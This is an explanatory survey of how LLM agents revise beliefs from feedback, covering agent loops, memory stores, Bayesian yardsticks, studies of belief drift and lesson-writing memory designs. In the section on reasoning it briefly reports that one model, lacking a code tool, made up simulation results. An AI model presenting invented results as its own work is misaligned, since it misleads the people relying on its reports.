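# Whether LLM agents can update their beliefs from feedback while in use, and why most keep a fixed prompt

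## What it means for an agent to update a belief

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a likely continuation. An LLM agent is a program that gives such a model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results to the model as more text. People use agents to write software, search databases and book travel. Agents often encounter facts that their developers could not supply in advance, for example that one booking service expects dates with the day first. An agent of the simplest design keeps nothing it learns after a session ends, so it would get the date format wrong again in the next session.

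A belief here is anything an agent treats as true when it acts. The term comes from belief-desire-intention agents, an older design that borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of humans as planners. Such an agent keeps an explicit belief base, and a belief revision function checks each new observation against it for contradictions, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe in a survey of the field. A programmer can read that belief base directly, but an LLM agent has no single list of beliefs to inspect. Its assumption about a date format, for example, may come from training data, its instructions or a note it wrote earlier, and often the only way to discover the assumption is to look at the requests the agent sends.

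### The agent loop

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers, and they store everything the model learned from it. In most deployments, the weights don't change between requests.

Everything else has to reach the model through its context window. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting input and output together. Codex is OpenAI's software agent, and its loop is typical. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output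 to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the growth of the context as

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)),

where C(t) is the context at step t, a(t) is the action, o(t) is the observation that came back, and ⊕ stands for appending to the transcript. Feedback is whatever in that return bears on whether the action worked. Often one line of text is both observation and feedback.

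The model retains nothing between calls, even within a session. Codex, for example, keeps its requests stateless, so the program sends the whole conversation again at every step, and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. An agent can use what happened a minute ago because the program includes the transcript in the new prompt.

### Where a belief can sit

The belief about the date format could be in any of four places, which differ most in what happens to the belief when the session ends.

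| Place | How a belief gets there | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts the numbers | Everything, exactly as it was before the session |
| Context window | The program adds instructions, actions and results | Nothing, unless the program saves it elsewhere |
| Text memory | A person or the agent writes a note to a file | The note, which has an effect only when the program loads it into a later context |
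| Vector index | The program stores a record together with its embedding | The record, which has an effect only when a search returns it |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. To search a vector index, the program computes the embedding of the current task and fetches the stored records whose embeddings are nearest to it. Nearness reflects subject matter, not truth, so "the service requires the day first" and "the service requires the month first" will probably have embeddings that are close together.

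The survey *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares memory stored in the model's weights with memory stored outside the model. A program can add, revise, merge or delete an entry in an outside store, and a person can inspect it. A change to the weights is harder to localise, and correcting it may take further editing or retraining. The survey also distinguishes memory from a long context window and a search tool, which people easily mistake for it. Memory requires decisions about what to store, when to revise it and how to resolve conflicts, and a system can have a long context window and a good search tool without making any of those decisions.

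Saving a note to disk does not guarantee that an agent will use it in later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins each session with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions written by people, and "auto memory" notes, which the agent writes from the user's corrections and its own discoveries. Auto memory is on by default, so Claude Code already departs from the simplest design. But it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes at the start of a session. A correct note about date formats on line 300 would therefore remain on disk but be missing from the agent's context when the next session starts.

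### What counts as an online update

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give the loop a formal shape. The agent cannot observe the true state of its environment, only part of it, so it maintains a belief state. From that state and the goal it makes a plan, and it turns the plan into an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, the agent observes some of the result and writes to its memory, and then it computes a new belief state from the old one, the memory, the action, the reward and the observation. Reduced to its core, the last step is

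b(t+1) = U(b(t), o(t), f(t)),

where b is what the agent believes, o the observation, f the feedback and U the update rule. What U consists of depends on where the belief sits. For a text memory it is an edit to a file, for a vector index the addition or removal of a record, and for the weights a step of training. The equation is silent on whether U is any good.

An online update is a change of this form that the agent makes during use, from feedback on its own actions, and that persists into later tasks. If a developer trains a new version of the model before release on documents that include the booking service's manual, the new version will know the date format, but this isn't an online update because no agent learned the format by acting. Retraining every few hours on the agent's own logs would count as making online updates to the weights, because the distinction depends on when the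 training happens and where the data comes from. The contents of a CLAUDE.md file persist into later tasks, but they aren't online updates if a person decided what they should be.

In-context learning, meaning adaptation to material in the model's current input, does not persist. The agent sees the error, switches to the other format and does well, but only until the session ends. It may also fail to adapt within the session. Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind commercial agents, and compared how likely each was to write a particular failing call before and after the failure entered its context. Over a fixed set of four candidate actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy, accounted for 83% of the rise. Deleting the failed attempt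 and starting again from a clean context made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, because it restored the context that had produced the failure. Opening a new session on the same task also restores that context.

When a Codex conversation exceeds a set number of tokens, the program replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Bolin calls this compaction. It saves space within one session, but it would be part of an online update only if the program kept the summary and loaded it into the next task. An evaluator can test whether an update helped by running the same tasks with and without the earlier experience. The difference in score is called the gain.

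### How much an agent can learn from each kind of feedback

A bare reward is the least informative kind of feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, put it at one bit per attempt when the outcome is simply success or failure. One bit is the maximum, and an agent receives that much only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten receives about 0.47 bits on average. If the agent fails a twenty-step task, the reward also doesn't show which step went wrong. Text feedback can locate the error, name the constraint that the action violated or suggest a fix. A full demonstration of the right solution provides even more information, but somebody has to produce it.

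Error messages are text feedback that the environment supplies automatically, and some are much more informative than others. If an agent is unsure which date format to use, the message "Invalid date, expected day first" answers the question, while a timeout error provides almost no evidence about the format.

Test results fall between a reward and an error message. A test suite returns several verdicts instead of one, often with a trace of where the program failed. But tests can be wrong, and an agent that trusted every failing test would discard some correct beliefs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of a widely used set of software-repair tasks. Among the audited problems, which models often failed, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but a later OpenAI audit estimated that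 about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

User feedback varies in how much an agent can learn from it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled user messages in 109 real conversations, using categories from earlier work. A user may say that the answer was wrong and supply the right one, say only that it was wrong, ask for missing information, or just rephrase the request. A correction that includes the right answer gives the agent a new belief to replace the old one. The agent can infer little from a rephrasing except that something was unsatisfactory, and the problem may have been the original request. These four kinds of feedback made up more than half of user messages late in long conversations. Praise was rare and not always trustworthy, since some users praised the model for complying with requests that it should have refused.

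An agent can also be badly wrong if it treats silence, meaning a response with no sign of trouble, as confirmation. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with real commercial services. The researchers asked one people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. With the size range written as "51,200", the service returned 28,417 records. With "51-200", it returned 160,884, exactly as many as with no size filter, because it had discarded the filter and still reported success. The researchers also sent deliberately malformed values across 27 vendors. All 111 malformed values produced an error where the vendor had published the rule in a form software could check, but 44 of 61 failed silently where the rule existed only as a sentence in the documentation. Twelve models, running as full agents, noticed these silent failures in 12% of cases and repaired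 none. Most of the researchers work for Monid, whose platform they used to reach the services.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured the same contrast under controlled conditions by injecting faults into the tools of six models over 24 tasks. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test environments produce some errors of their own. Adding an instruction to check each result did not improve detection.

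### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

How far should a piece of feedback move a belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(feedback if the belief is true) / P(feedback if the belief is false).

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the booking service expects the month first, which is odds of 4 to 1. It sends a request and gets an error that is four times as likely if the belief is wrong as if it is right. Multiplying the odds by 1/4 gives 1 to 1, so confidence should fall to 50%. A second error of the same strength brings the odds to 1 to 4 and confidence to 20%. Neither error disproves the belief, so an agent that dropped it entirely after the first would be overreacting.

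The second step holds only if the second error is new evidence. If the service always answers identical requests the same way, resending the request will return the same error whichever format is right. The fraction is then 1, so confidence should stay at 50%, and the agent has to change something to learn more.

The rule also applies when no error appears. If we use Li and colleagues' figure of 44 in 61 as the chance that a wrong value passes without an error, and assume that a right value always passes, a clean response multiplies the odds that the value is right by 61/44, or about 1.4. That raises confidence from 80% to only 85%. Where software checks the format, hardly any wrong values pass, so one clean response is nearly conclusive.

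If each session ends after one error, an agent that keeps nothing between sessions starts each one at 80% and falls to 50%. It could go through a hundred sessions without ever reaching 20%. An agent that carries its odds forward reaches 20% after the second error and about 6% after the third. It can do this without storing a number. A note that two requests with different dates both failed would be enough, provided the model gives it proper weight.

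## How well models revise beliefs within one session

Before adding memory to an agent, a builder can test whether the model gives evidence its proper weight. The builder measures the model's belief, puts the evidence in the context window, measures the belief again, and compares the change with the one Bayes' rule prescribes. A model that draws the wrong conclusion from two failed requests in its context will probably draw the wrong conclusion from a note about them too.

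### How to measure a belief

Asking a model for a probability is an imperfect way to measure what it believes, because its actions may not agree with its answer. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this agreement on diagnosis tasks from four medical settings. A model was given a patient's details and asked how probable a condition was, then given the same details in a separate context and asked for a decision. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so they drew on information that the probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

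An evaluator with access to a model's output probabilities can use them to measure its beliefs instead of asking it to state a number. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) poses a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability of each answer letter, rotating the options to cancel any preference for a position in the list. But a single probability doesn't show how firmly the model holds that estimate. A model that gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip may be certain that the coin is fair, or it may have no idea how the coin is biased. Ten heads in a row should change its estimate much more in the second case.

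Choices are closer to what a builder cares about, but they are a coarse measure of belief. An agent that is 55% sure the booking service expects the month first will send the same request as one that is 99% sure, so an agent's belief could change a lot without changing its behaviour.

Bets can show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and a model gives one of them 60% and the other 50%. It should then be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each event, that together pay out exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of real events. When they asked for related forecasts in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a Dutch book for almost every combination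 of model and probability rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The test only detects contradictions, so a model could pass it and still be inaccurate. The difference matters for agents that work across many sessions, because each session is a separate chat.

The evaluator also needs a reference. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule puts the probability of heads after n flips at

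(1 + number of heads) / (2 + n).

If every bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, eight heads in ten flips make the probability of heads on the next flip 9/12, or 75%. A model that answers 95% has updated too much, and one that answers 55% too little. With several hypotheses, a common measure of the gap between the model's probabilities and the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over hypotheses of p × log(p/q), where p is the reference probability and q the model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that the evidence leaves open.

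A model's revised beliefs can be compared with an exact correct answer only when someone has specified how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. In open-ended tasks, an evaluator can ask the model for those probabilities and compute what it should believe as a result. This tests whether the model is consistent with itself, but doesn't test whether its assumptions are right.

### What older models got wrong

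In an early study, *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) adapted three learning tasks from cognitive psychology and found that language models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. Under a standard learning rule, this asymmetry makes estimates too high. The learner estimates an option's value as V and, after each outcome r, adds α(r − V), where α is the learning rate. If the option yields 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones (made-up values), V settles where the upward and downward updates balance, at 0.3(1 − V) = 0.1V, which gives 0.75. The true average is 0.5, so the learner would keep overrating a tool that works half the time, however long it used it.

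The asymmetry reversed when the feedback concerned options the model had not chosen, and it disappeared when the task implied no agency. So the models gave more weight to evidence that their own choice had been right. Schubert and colleagues saw similar patterns in idealised agents derived through reinforcement learning over many tasks, which suggests that the bias isn't just a habit copied from human writing. The experiments are almost three years old and may not describe current models.

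Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found a different fault in Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. They had it play two-player poker and elicited 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hand, which they compared with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also included the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only reference, but only by 0.014 on a distance scale that runs from 0 to at most 1. The model made a larger error about how common weak hands are, giving them 17%, compared with 66% in the reference. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the updates the evidence justified was only about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, although the beliefs did move, by roughly the same amount whatever the opponent did. Telling the model to be more cautious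 wouldn't fix this, because smaller updates would be just as unrelated to the evidence.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 (April 2025) fails to learn from feedback is weaker. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) had it play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds a session and recorded 6,950 decisions. The machine doubled the stake with a probability of 50%, 35%, or one that rose after each loss, and the model had to work out the odds from the results. The prompt cast it as a rich, middle-income or poor player. As a poor player, it kept going for 37.4 rounds on average, and its bets and stated risk scores settled within about five rounds. The correlation between round number and risk score was 0.032, which Dubedy takes as a sign of rigid beliefs.

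A good reasoner could produce that number too, because it has no reason to keep raising its risk estimate on a machine with constant odds. If it raised its estimate on the bad machine and lowered it on the fair one, the two trends would partly cancel in the pooled data. Fifty rounds also provide limited evidence. A full session on the 35% machine contains about 17 wins, a record 13 times as likely from that machine as from a fair one. Four wins in the first ten rounds are less than 1.2 times as likely. It was therefore reasonable for the model to label this machine "uncertain" most of the time, as it did in 93% of rounds. There is firmer evidence that the prompt strongly affected the model's play. As a rich player instructed to preserve wealth, the model stopped after 1.1 rounds on average, so it saw almost no feedback to learn from.

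Samanta and colleagues measured this more cleanly in seven open models from 2024, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Over 100 coin flips, the models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. In a second task, the models had to infer which of four types a film viewer belonged to and predict that viewer's rating of another film. The larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. A builder should therefore test the predictions the agent will act on, because they can be wrong even when the belief behind them is correct.

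### What reasoning changes

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Filbry and colleagues tested two open models from 2024 and three from 2026 with this reasoning mode on and off. In twenty questions, the model had to identify an animal. In ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory, it had to identify which of eight protein classes a sample belonged to after up to six experiments. The ProteinWorld prompt gave the starting probabilities and fully described how each class affects the results, so finding the right answer required only calculation.

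Without reasoning, all five models differed greatly from the reference after a few experiments. They gave the correct answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three 2026 models came close to the exact probabilities in ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B kept pace with the Bayesian program throughout. In twenty questions, which tested self-consistency, Gemma 4 31B remained mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were numerical slips. The models also often used thousands of tokens to recheck a correct result.

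A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the solver has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, correctly identified this need, but it had no way to run code and made up the results. When the researchers gave it a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and its answer matched the reference. An agent that has to weigh complicated evidence should therefore be able to run code.

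These results overturn the older ones on calculation, and stronger models will probably calculate at least as well. But before agents can apply Bayes' rule, they usually have to estimate how likely each result is under each hypothesis. ProteinWorld specifies this, whereas a booking agent isn't told how often the service rejects a correct date. Agents also have to decide what to try next, and reasoning seems to help less with that. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML conference, separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. Extended reasoning greatly improved interpretation but only modestly improved gathering.

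*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could predict how each of 391 people would change their opinions after reading Reddit comments. The simulated opinions changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller steps, and many of the people did not change their opinions at all. The experiment measured how well models imitate people, so it doesn't show how the models themselves weigh evidence.

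### Telling revision from drift

A model can also change its beliefs with little reason. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety queries, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. When the other model used facts to persuade it, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed fewer, 24.9% and 27.2% respectively. Reading with no attempt at persuasion had smaller effects. After reading long texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. All three models date from 2025.

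Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position. After GPT-5 researched a topic on the web, 1.7% of its stated answers and 9.9% of its actions changed, so an evaluator who checked only stated answers would have missed most of the shift.

These percentages alone are not evidence of a fault, because a moral dilemma has no reference answer and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, which is caused by new evidence, from drift, which is caused by conversational pressure. The benchmark tests how well models follow users' changing opinions, but its design would also suit tests of an agent's own beliefs. Some sessions introduce a new fact, others apply pressure without one, and the annotators work from a log of every fact introduced.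 Among models of the GPT-4o generation, those that adapted most readily to the user were poor at resisting drift, and those that stuck to facts missed users' genuine changes of mind. A test of stability alone would therefore give the best score to an agent that never revises its beliefs.

One way to isolate drift is to keep the evidence the same and change how the model receives it. Samanta and colleagues took accounts of social conflicts from Reddit and had the model either read them passively or receive them while talking to the person involved. Taking part in the conversation produced a persistent bias in that person's favour, which the facts cannot explain because they were the same in both cases.

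Geng and colleagues took the opposite approach, keeping the text but removing the evidence. They used embeddings to find the sentences most closely related to each political question and masked them before the model read the text. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases, both when it read the original and when 200 sentences were masked. They conclude that the text's broader framing caused the shifts more than any specific information did. The control is suggestive but incomplete, because a text of 80,000 words, the maximum they used, has perhaps 4,000 sentences, and the unmasked ones can still contain arguments that bear on the question.

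A third test needs no reference answer. A Bayesian reasoner cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it could, it should have moved already. For example, the agent that is 80% sure of the month-first format might expect an error with a probability of 20% if it is right and 80% if it is wrong. The overall chance of an error is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. An error would lower its confidence to 50%, and a success would raise it to about 94%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 94%, which is 80% again. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

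*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to a model that repeatedly reads its own outputs. These outputs contain no new information about the world, so the model's belief may change, but it should not move in a predictable direction. Language models had broken this rule in earlier experiments on simple artificial data. Agents are exposed to the problem because much of the text in their context is their own writing.

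A model's beliefs can drift without its answers showing it. In the game used in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), the model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The item it is most inclined to name can change between turns while every answer stays consistent with the earlier ones, so the transcript shows no contradiction. The transcript also doesn't record the original choice, so the model has nothing to check itself against.

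### Beliefs that go astray over a long task

In a task with many steps, a wrong belief affects what the agent looks for next. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief deviation" for the growing gap between what an agent believes and the true state of the problem. Past a certain point, the agent enters what the paper calls a "belief trap", where it loses track of what it has established and asks repetitive or uninformative questions.

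This also harms training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts its weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. Suppose an agent asks five good questions, misreads the answer to the sixth and spends fourteen more steps going in circles. The attempt fails, and training may make the five good questions less likely too. The researchers' method, T3, ends an attempt when it detects excessive deviation, so that the useless later steps don't affect how training treats the good questions. On five tasks, Zou and colleagues report gains of up to 30 points and up to 34% fewer tokens. T3 acts only during training, so it can't help a model get out of a trap during use.

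Another remedy is to make the agent write down its belief and act only on that. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) splits each step into two calls to the model. The first call receives the old belief, the last action and the new observation, and returns a new belief in plain language. The second receives only the instructions and that belief, and returns an action. In a word-guessing game, the belief might list the letters ruled out and the positions known so far. This design removes much of the doubt about whether a stated belief guides behaviour, because the model has no other record of the task when it chooses an action.

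Lidayan and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including word and code puzzles, a murder mystery and customer service, with three models that were at the frontier in 2025. On most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as it did with the full history, but DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 generally did worse. Once a mistake entered the written belief, the agent carried it from step to step and could not go back to the original observations to correct it. The models also invented memories of earlier steps. When a customer replied "I'm not sure", the agent often left its belief unchanged and asked the same question again. Gumaan's small models likewise repeated themselves more when a failed attempt disappeared from their context.

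Asking for a written belief while keeping the history rarely beat keeping the history alone and was sometimes much worse, even though it would seem to avoid these problems. Training worked better. In a three-digit code-breaking game, a program can calculate exactly which codes remain possible, so the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for every written belief that matched the program's answer. They stopped grading after the first wrong belief in each game to avoid penalizing the model for errors carried over from earlier beliefs. On a test that replaced the ten digits with sixteen letters, the trained model did about 20% better than a version that saw the full history.

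Most real tasks have no exact answer to grade against. For a task in which the agent helps a user write code, Lidayan and colleagues instead rewarded beliefs that made the latest observation easier to predict, since such beliefs should contain the information in that observation. A belief that copied the observation word for word would also score well. The extra reward sped up learning, but by the end of training ABBEL performed no better with it than without it. Both versions passed about 46% of the hidden tests and used at most half as much memory as the full-history agent, which passed 53%.

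### Training a model to imitate Bayes' rule

A model can also learn to update from examples. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task in which, over five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The assistant has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers measured its accuracy on 100 new sets of flights after the first and last rounds. Random guessing scores 33%.

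| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most untrained models hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often relied on simple rules, such as "everyone wants the cheapest flight". Prompting these models to reason step by step did not help, whereas reasoning modes did help the 2026 models that Filbry and colleagues tested.

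Training a model to imitate the Bayesian program works better than training it on answers that are always correct, even though the program is often wrong. In the first round, the correct answer depends on what the user wants, which the model can't yet know. The program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, so a model that learns to reproduce it has to learn how the evidence and the guess are related.

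Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied what trained versions of Gemma 2 had learned. The Bayes-trained version made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity could recover an estimate of the user's preferences from both versions, and the estimate was more accurate in the Bayes-trained one. When the researchers inserted that version's beliefs into the other, the other's recommendations improved but remained worse than the Bayes-trained version's. Bayes training had therefore improved both the model's beliefs and how the model used them.

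Qiu and colleagues trained models only on flight recommendations, but the models also improved at recommending hotels and at a web-shopping task with real products, for which a full Bayesian program would be hard to write. In all of these tasks, though, the model infers a person's fixed preferences from that person's choices. These experiments don't show that the same training would help an agent interpret an error message or notice that a preference has changed.

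*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to gathering evidence. Its Bayesian teacher picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most, and the student model learns to write out its beliefs. For example, before recommending a film, it writes an estimate of the user's tastes and a score for every candidate, then recommends the highest-scoring one. A program could save that written estimate for the next session. In the flight task, the training persists in the weights, but what the model has inferred about a particular user is lost when the context is cleared.

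## Writing lessons from feedback into a text memory

An agent that keeps its beliefs in a text memory needs five steps to get from feedback to a useful note:

1. Record the episode: the observations, actions and outcome of one attempt.
2. Judge whether the attempt succeeded.
3. Extract a lesson.
4. Merge the lesson into the store.
5. Load it into the context of later tasks.

### Choices at each step

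The record should contain enough to check the lesson later. Lidayan and colleagues' agents kept only a written belief and could not correct their mistakes because they no longer had the original observations. Full records are long, so *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory method developed largely at Google, records the agent's written reasoning instead of the web pages it saw. If the agent misread a page, however, the record preserves the misreading. A builder can avoid this trade-off by keeping full transcripts on disk and linking each lesson to its source. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session produced each memory.

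The system then has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The best evidence is usually an error message, a test result or a correct answer from outside. Where there is none, a model can read the record and judge the outcome, as in ReasoningBank. After a success, the model looks for a strategy to repeat, and after a failure it looks for a mistake to avoid. If a failure is wrongly judged a success, the model may record a mistake as a recommended strategy.

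The main choice in extracting a lesson is how far to generalise. Ouyang and colleagues compared several options using Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The agent completed 40.5% of tasks with no memory and 42.1% with Synapse, an older method that stores raw records of past attempts. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines taken from successful attempts, reached 44.1%. ReasoningBank, which stores short strategies and warnings, reached 48.8%. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. A failed attempt contains no routine worth copying, so it helps only if the model can turn it into a warning.

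A model can also extract better lessons by comparing several attempts at the same task. When the agent made five attempts at each task and looked for what distinguished the good ones, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. This suits tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as a search, but not tasks like booking a flight, where five attempts could produce five bookings.

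ReasoningBank appends each new lesson to its memory, which loses nothing but lets contradictory entries pile up. Asking a model to rewrite the whole memory can resolve the contradictions, but details may disappear over many rewrites. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the memory as separate numbered items. A model proposes additions and ordinary code merges them, so an update to one item can't erase another. On a financial labelling task, ACE processed all the examples in 5,503 seconds for $2.90, while a method that rewrites its memory took 65,104 seconds and cost $17.70.

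The program can also store more than one answer when the evidence doesn't settle a question. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, a system that keeps rival conclusions, each with a probability, and updates them as evidence arrives. Most text memories record only one conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether it was nearly certain or a guess.

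At the start of a later task, the program can load the whole memory or search it for relevant entries. ReasoningBank searches by embedding and adds the best matches to the agent's instructions. ACE loads a long "playbook" in full and relies on caching to reduce the cost, since the model provider can reuse its earlier processing of unchanged text. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of ACE's input tokens came from the cache, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%. Loading everything also avoids the risk that a search misses an entry the agent needs, but it becomes impractical once the memory outgrows the context window.

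### A worked example

Suppose an agent uses the booking service to look for a hotel on 25 December 2026 and writes the date as "12/25/2026". The service replies, "Invalid date, expected day first." The agent sends "25/12/2026" and receives a list of hotels. Judging the outcome is easy here, because the second request worked and only the order of the date had changed. The model writes a lesson:

> Booking service: write dates with the day first.

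This is a reasonable summary, but it covers more than the hotel search, which is all the agent has tested. A week later, with the note in its context, the agent looks for a car to rent on 14 February 2027. It sends "14/02/2027" and gets the error "Invalid month: 14."

The service may have changed its format everywhere, or the car search may always have differed from the hotel search. The error is equally likely in both cases, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative odds. Replacing the note with "month first" would be right if the format changed everywhere, but would break the agent's hotel searches if only the car search uses that format. The agent can check which is true by sending "14/02/2027" to the hotel search.

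The choice of date matters. "05/06/2027" is valid in both orders, so the service would accept it either way and might return rooms for the wrong month. Only a day after the 12th can expose a wrong format. Suppose the hotel search accepts "14/02/2027" and the car search accepts "02/14/2027". The agent can now replace its note with a more precise one:

> The hotel search takes dates with the day first; 25/12/2026 and 14/02/2027 both worked. The car search takes the month first; 02/14/2027 worked and 14/02/2027 failed. The order for other searches is unknown. Testing with a day after the 12th can show which order a search uses, because earlier dates can be valid in both orders.

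The new entry records when each format applies and the evidence for it. It also records what the agent doesn't know, so that the agent won't apply the hotel rule to flights by default in a later session.

### How the main designs differ

*Reflexion* (2023) established the basic pattern, in which the model turns the reward from each attempt into a short written reflection and the program adds it to the context for the next attempt. The paper reports that after 12 rounds of learning, this method beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It also reports gains of 20% on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and up to 11% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems.

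Reflexion's memory is usually small. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a recent version that holds at most three reflections and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises methods like Reflexion for building context for single interactions, which prevents knowledge from accumulating. A reflection doesn't count as an online update if it helps only with the next try at the same task.

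In *ExpeL* (2023), an agent practises on a set of training tasks, extracts general insights from them, and uses those insights on new tasks. It did better than similar agents without this experience, and insights from one set of tasks could also help with a different set. But the agent learns only before it goes into use, so if it later meets a new date format, it has no procedure for adding it.

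In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025), the model learns while in use. As tasks arrive, it updates a memory of reusable strategies and pieces of code, which it selects from its own work without needing the correct answers.

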